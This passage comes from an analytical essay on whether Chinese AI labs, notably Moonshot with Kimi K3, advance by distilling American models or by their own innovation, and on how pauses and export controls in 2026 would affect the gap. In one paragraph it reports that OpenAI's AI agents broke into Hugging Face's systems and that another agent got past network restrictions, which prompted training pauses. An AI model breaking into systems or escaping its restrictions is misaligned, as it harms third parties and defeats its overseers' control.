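| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real gains on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| New methods that Western labs did not already have | 10% |

Leech divided the 15% into three kinds of copying. Imitating Claude's answers accounts for 3 percentage points, using American models to grade Moonshot's own training material accounts for 5, and keeping only answers that an American model rated as good accounts for 7.

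mtslive uses the breakdown to argue that slowing American labs would probably slow Chinese ones too. But Leech was dividing up only K3's "outsized benchmark gains", meaning the part of its scores that needed a special explanation. The 15% is not the share of K3's ability that came from Claude, which could be larger or smaller. One critic also objected that Leech gave no credit to methods that merely save computing power, although a lab can use what it saves to train a larger model.

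Comparing the two main stages of training may be more useful. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data, and post-training refines its performance on particular tasks. Distillation helps mostly with post-training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put K3's pretraining about eight months behind the frontier, while thezvi's best guess for the whole model was six months. If both are right, K3 made up about two months in post-training, and distillation probably explains only part of that. Both figures are personal estimates, so the difference between them is very uncertain.

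Distillation also doesn't have to depend on the safety-motivated labs. After OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences, Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta instead, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. If OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Chinese labs could still have distilled models from other American firms, provided those firms had built any worth copying.

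### Evidence that Chinese labs advance by themselves

Methods now move in both directions. mtslive finds the dependence argument plausible but still credits Chinese labs with pioneering several techniques now central to American models. Similarly, Leech's breakdown gave Moonshot no credit for some of its methods because he assumed Western labs already used something equivalent, and he traced two of these methods to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. If he is right, American labs had also adopted these Chinese ideas, so K3 gained no advantage over American models from them.

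Other methods can't be clearly credited to either country. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which takes less computation to relate each word in a text to the words before it. Interconnects traces this family of methods to largely academic work published by late 2024. By mid-2026 Alibaba, Nvidia and the American research institute Ai2 were all using related designs. Labs in both countries draw on the same public research, so a Chinese lab that uses a published idea isn't necessarily following an American competitor.

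Moonshot says its design and training changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into ability as K2, which was released a year earlier. Interconnects concludes from K3 that Chinese companies can do more than follow others quickly, and that distillation contributed little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, also thought K3 had disproved the idea that Chinese models are good "just because they distill".

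These arguments show that Chinese labs do more than copy answers, but they are weaker evidence that g is high, because distillation is only one way to follow. A lab also saves money when it knows which approaches worked elsewhere and can skip the ones that failed. Interconnects itself suggests that Chinese labs are efficient partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing the next paradigm. They would lose some of that efficiency if they had to go first.

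Chinese labs don't seem to lack talent. Even thezvi, who rejects the idea that Chinese researchers are better than American ones, accepts that China has many excellent researchers. Interconnects describes a visit to Moonshot during which the researchers were shocked by a joke that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand advanced chips to work with.

Chinese labs also learn quickly from each other. Willison (2025) quotes an assessment that many Chinese companies took only about six months to get close to the best open models, and that some began only after DeepSeek's success. By then Chinese labs made many of the best open models, so the newcomers were partly following other Chinese labs. Without American labs, one successful Chinese lab could have helped the others progress in the same way, but someone would still have had to go first.

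The government's aims are another reason to expect independent progress. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, as China Leadership Monitor notes. That was three years before GPT-3, so Beijing didn't need OpenAI to interest it in AI. But it may have needed DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion of the board game Go, two months before the plan appeared. And a general ambition to lead in AI didn't cause any Chinese lab to build a giant language model before OpenAI did.

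Chinese officials now seem to believe that China has technology of its own to protect. *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was asking companies and researchers where China had developed an edge, and was considering limits on releasing or exporting the technology involved. The discussions were at an early stage, but Beijing would have little reason to hold them if it thought Chinese labs merely copied American models.

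This evidence rules out a g of zero today. It doesn't show whether g is close to the frontier's speed or a small fraction of it, and the model's results differ enormously between those cases.

### Did the American pauses of 2026 provide a test?

If American labs stopped advancing, Chinese labs that innovate would carry on, while those that copy would soon run out of things to copy. In 2026 some American labs stopped part of their work, which is at most a partial test of how much Chinese labs depend on copying.

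The best-known event of that summer was an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its supporters included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they turned to the government because each lab feared losing ground if it slowed down alone.

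The real pauses were narrower. After its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past network restrictions, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

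None of this measurably slowed frontier AI development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, a new leading model, in early September. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its development while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. Global Times is state-run and considers the campaign a commercial manoeuvre, but Astra's release is not in dispute.

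Even if every American lab had halted for three months, it would have been hard to tell whether China was copying or innovating. In the model, the copier's gap falls from 5 points to 2.4 and the innovator's to 1.5. That difference is less than a point, while a single new AI model can move the measured gap by several. After a full year the two cases would be easy to distinguish, because the copier would have stalled just below the old frontier and the innovator would be about 7.5 points above it.

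Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown support the claim that China would keep racing if America slowed down. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month, and a DeepSeek engineer said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". These reactions don't show how fast Chinese labs could progress with nobody ahead of them, because the labs still had plenty of American results to absorb.

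The American restrictions of late 2026 come closer to an experiment, because they make copying harder while the frontier keeps advancing. That resembles the third counterfactual, a less open frontier. In the model, halving the speed of copying eventually doubles the gap for both kinds of follower, but the copier's gap grows faster at first. After a year, the copier would be seven months behind and the innovator five.

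In one early case, losing access to answers from American models seems to have slowed a Chinese company's project without stopping the company's progress. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one of Reuters' sources. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, smaller model and says can match much larger ones.

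The US also restricted compute at almost the same time, which makes the effect of blocking distillation harder to isolate. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects blocks on distillation to delay the smaller updates between flagships, because these rely on post-training, and the loss of compute to delay the flagships themselves, because they need large pretraining runs.

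Chan's distinction is sensible. Blocking distillation lowers c and taking away chips lowers g, but a single overall measure of the gap can't separate the two effects. If the gap widens in 2027, as he expects in the near term, that would be consistent both with Chinese labs being copiers and with their being innovators short of chips.

Dependence on chips is also different from dependence on the safety-motivated labs. Nvidia, which designs the chips Moonshot wants, would have existed without OpenAI or Anthropic.

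### If other American firms had set the frontier

Removing the three labs would much more likely have delayed the US frontier than eliminated it. Google had invented the transformer and had built a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but had not opened it to the general public. The main uncertainty is how long the delay would have been.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, even though Google and Meta had money, talent and the example of ChatGPT. Without that example, they might have taken longer to catch up, so a delay of a year or more seems a reasonable estimate for that generation of models. Competition from OpenAI may also have changed what other firms tried to build. If so, today's American industry is a poor guide to what they would have built without that competition.

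If the delay had been two years, a Chinese copier would have reached each level of ability two years later than it did. The innovator in the example would have lost only the 3 points a year it gained from copying. After two years it would have been 6 points below its actual level, or about half a year behind its actual progress. Either way, Chinese AI would be less advanced than it is today. This is true of any follower that gets some benefit from copying, so it doesn't depend on how large g is.

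The delay could nonetheless have improved China's position relative to the United States. In July 2026 Interconnects ranked Moonshot third among AI developers by the performance of their best models, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Removing the top two would put a Chinese company first. This is only suggestive evidence of what would have happened without those two labs, because Moonshot and the American firms below it had all learned from them. New American models also soon pushed Moonshot's K3 down other rankings.

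This question also depends on an old value of g. Between 2017 and 2020, Chinese labs had access to the transformer paper, but none tried to build anything like GPT-3, and neither did most American companies. OpenAI mainly added the conviction that a much bigger model would be worth its cost, and Gwern's account of Chinese caution suggests that a lab in Beijing would have found it hard to act on such a conviction first. Chinese labs are far stronger now, but partly because they responded to OpenAI's results, so evidence that they could lead from 2026 onwards would not show that they would have started on their own in 2020.

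Without the safety-motivated labs, serious Chinese work on large language models would probably have begun later, most likely after some other American firm had demonstrated the approach. My reading of this evidence is too tentative to give a date.

Looser export controls could have partly offset that delay. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT, officials in Washington came to fear that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and decided that the United States had to stop China from getting there. The first sweeping chip controls came nearly two months before ChatGPT, but some of the later tightening may have been a reaction to it. Without the US safety-motivated labs, Chinese labs might therefore have had more chips to work with, though less to copy.
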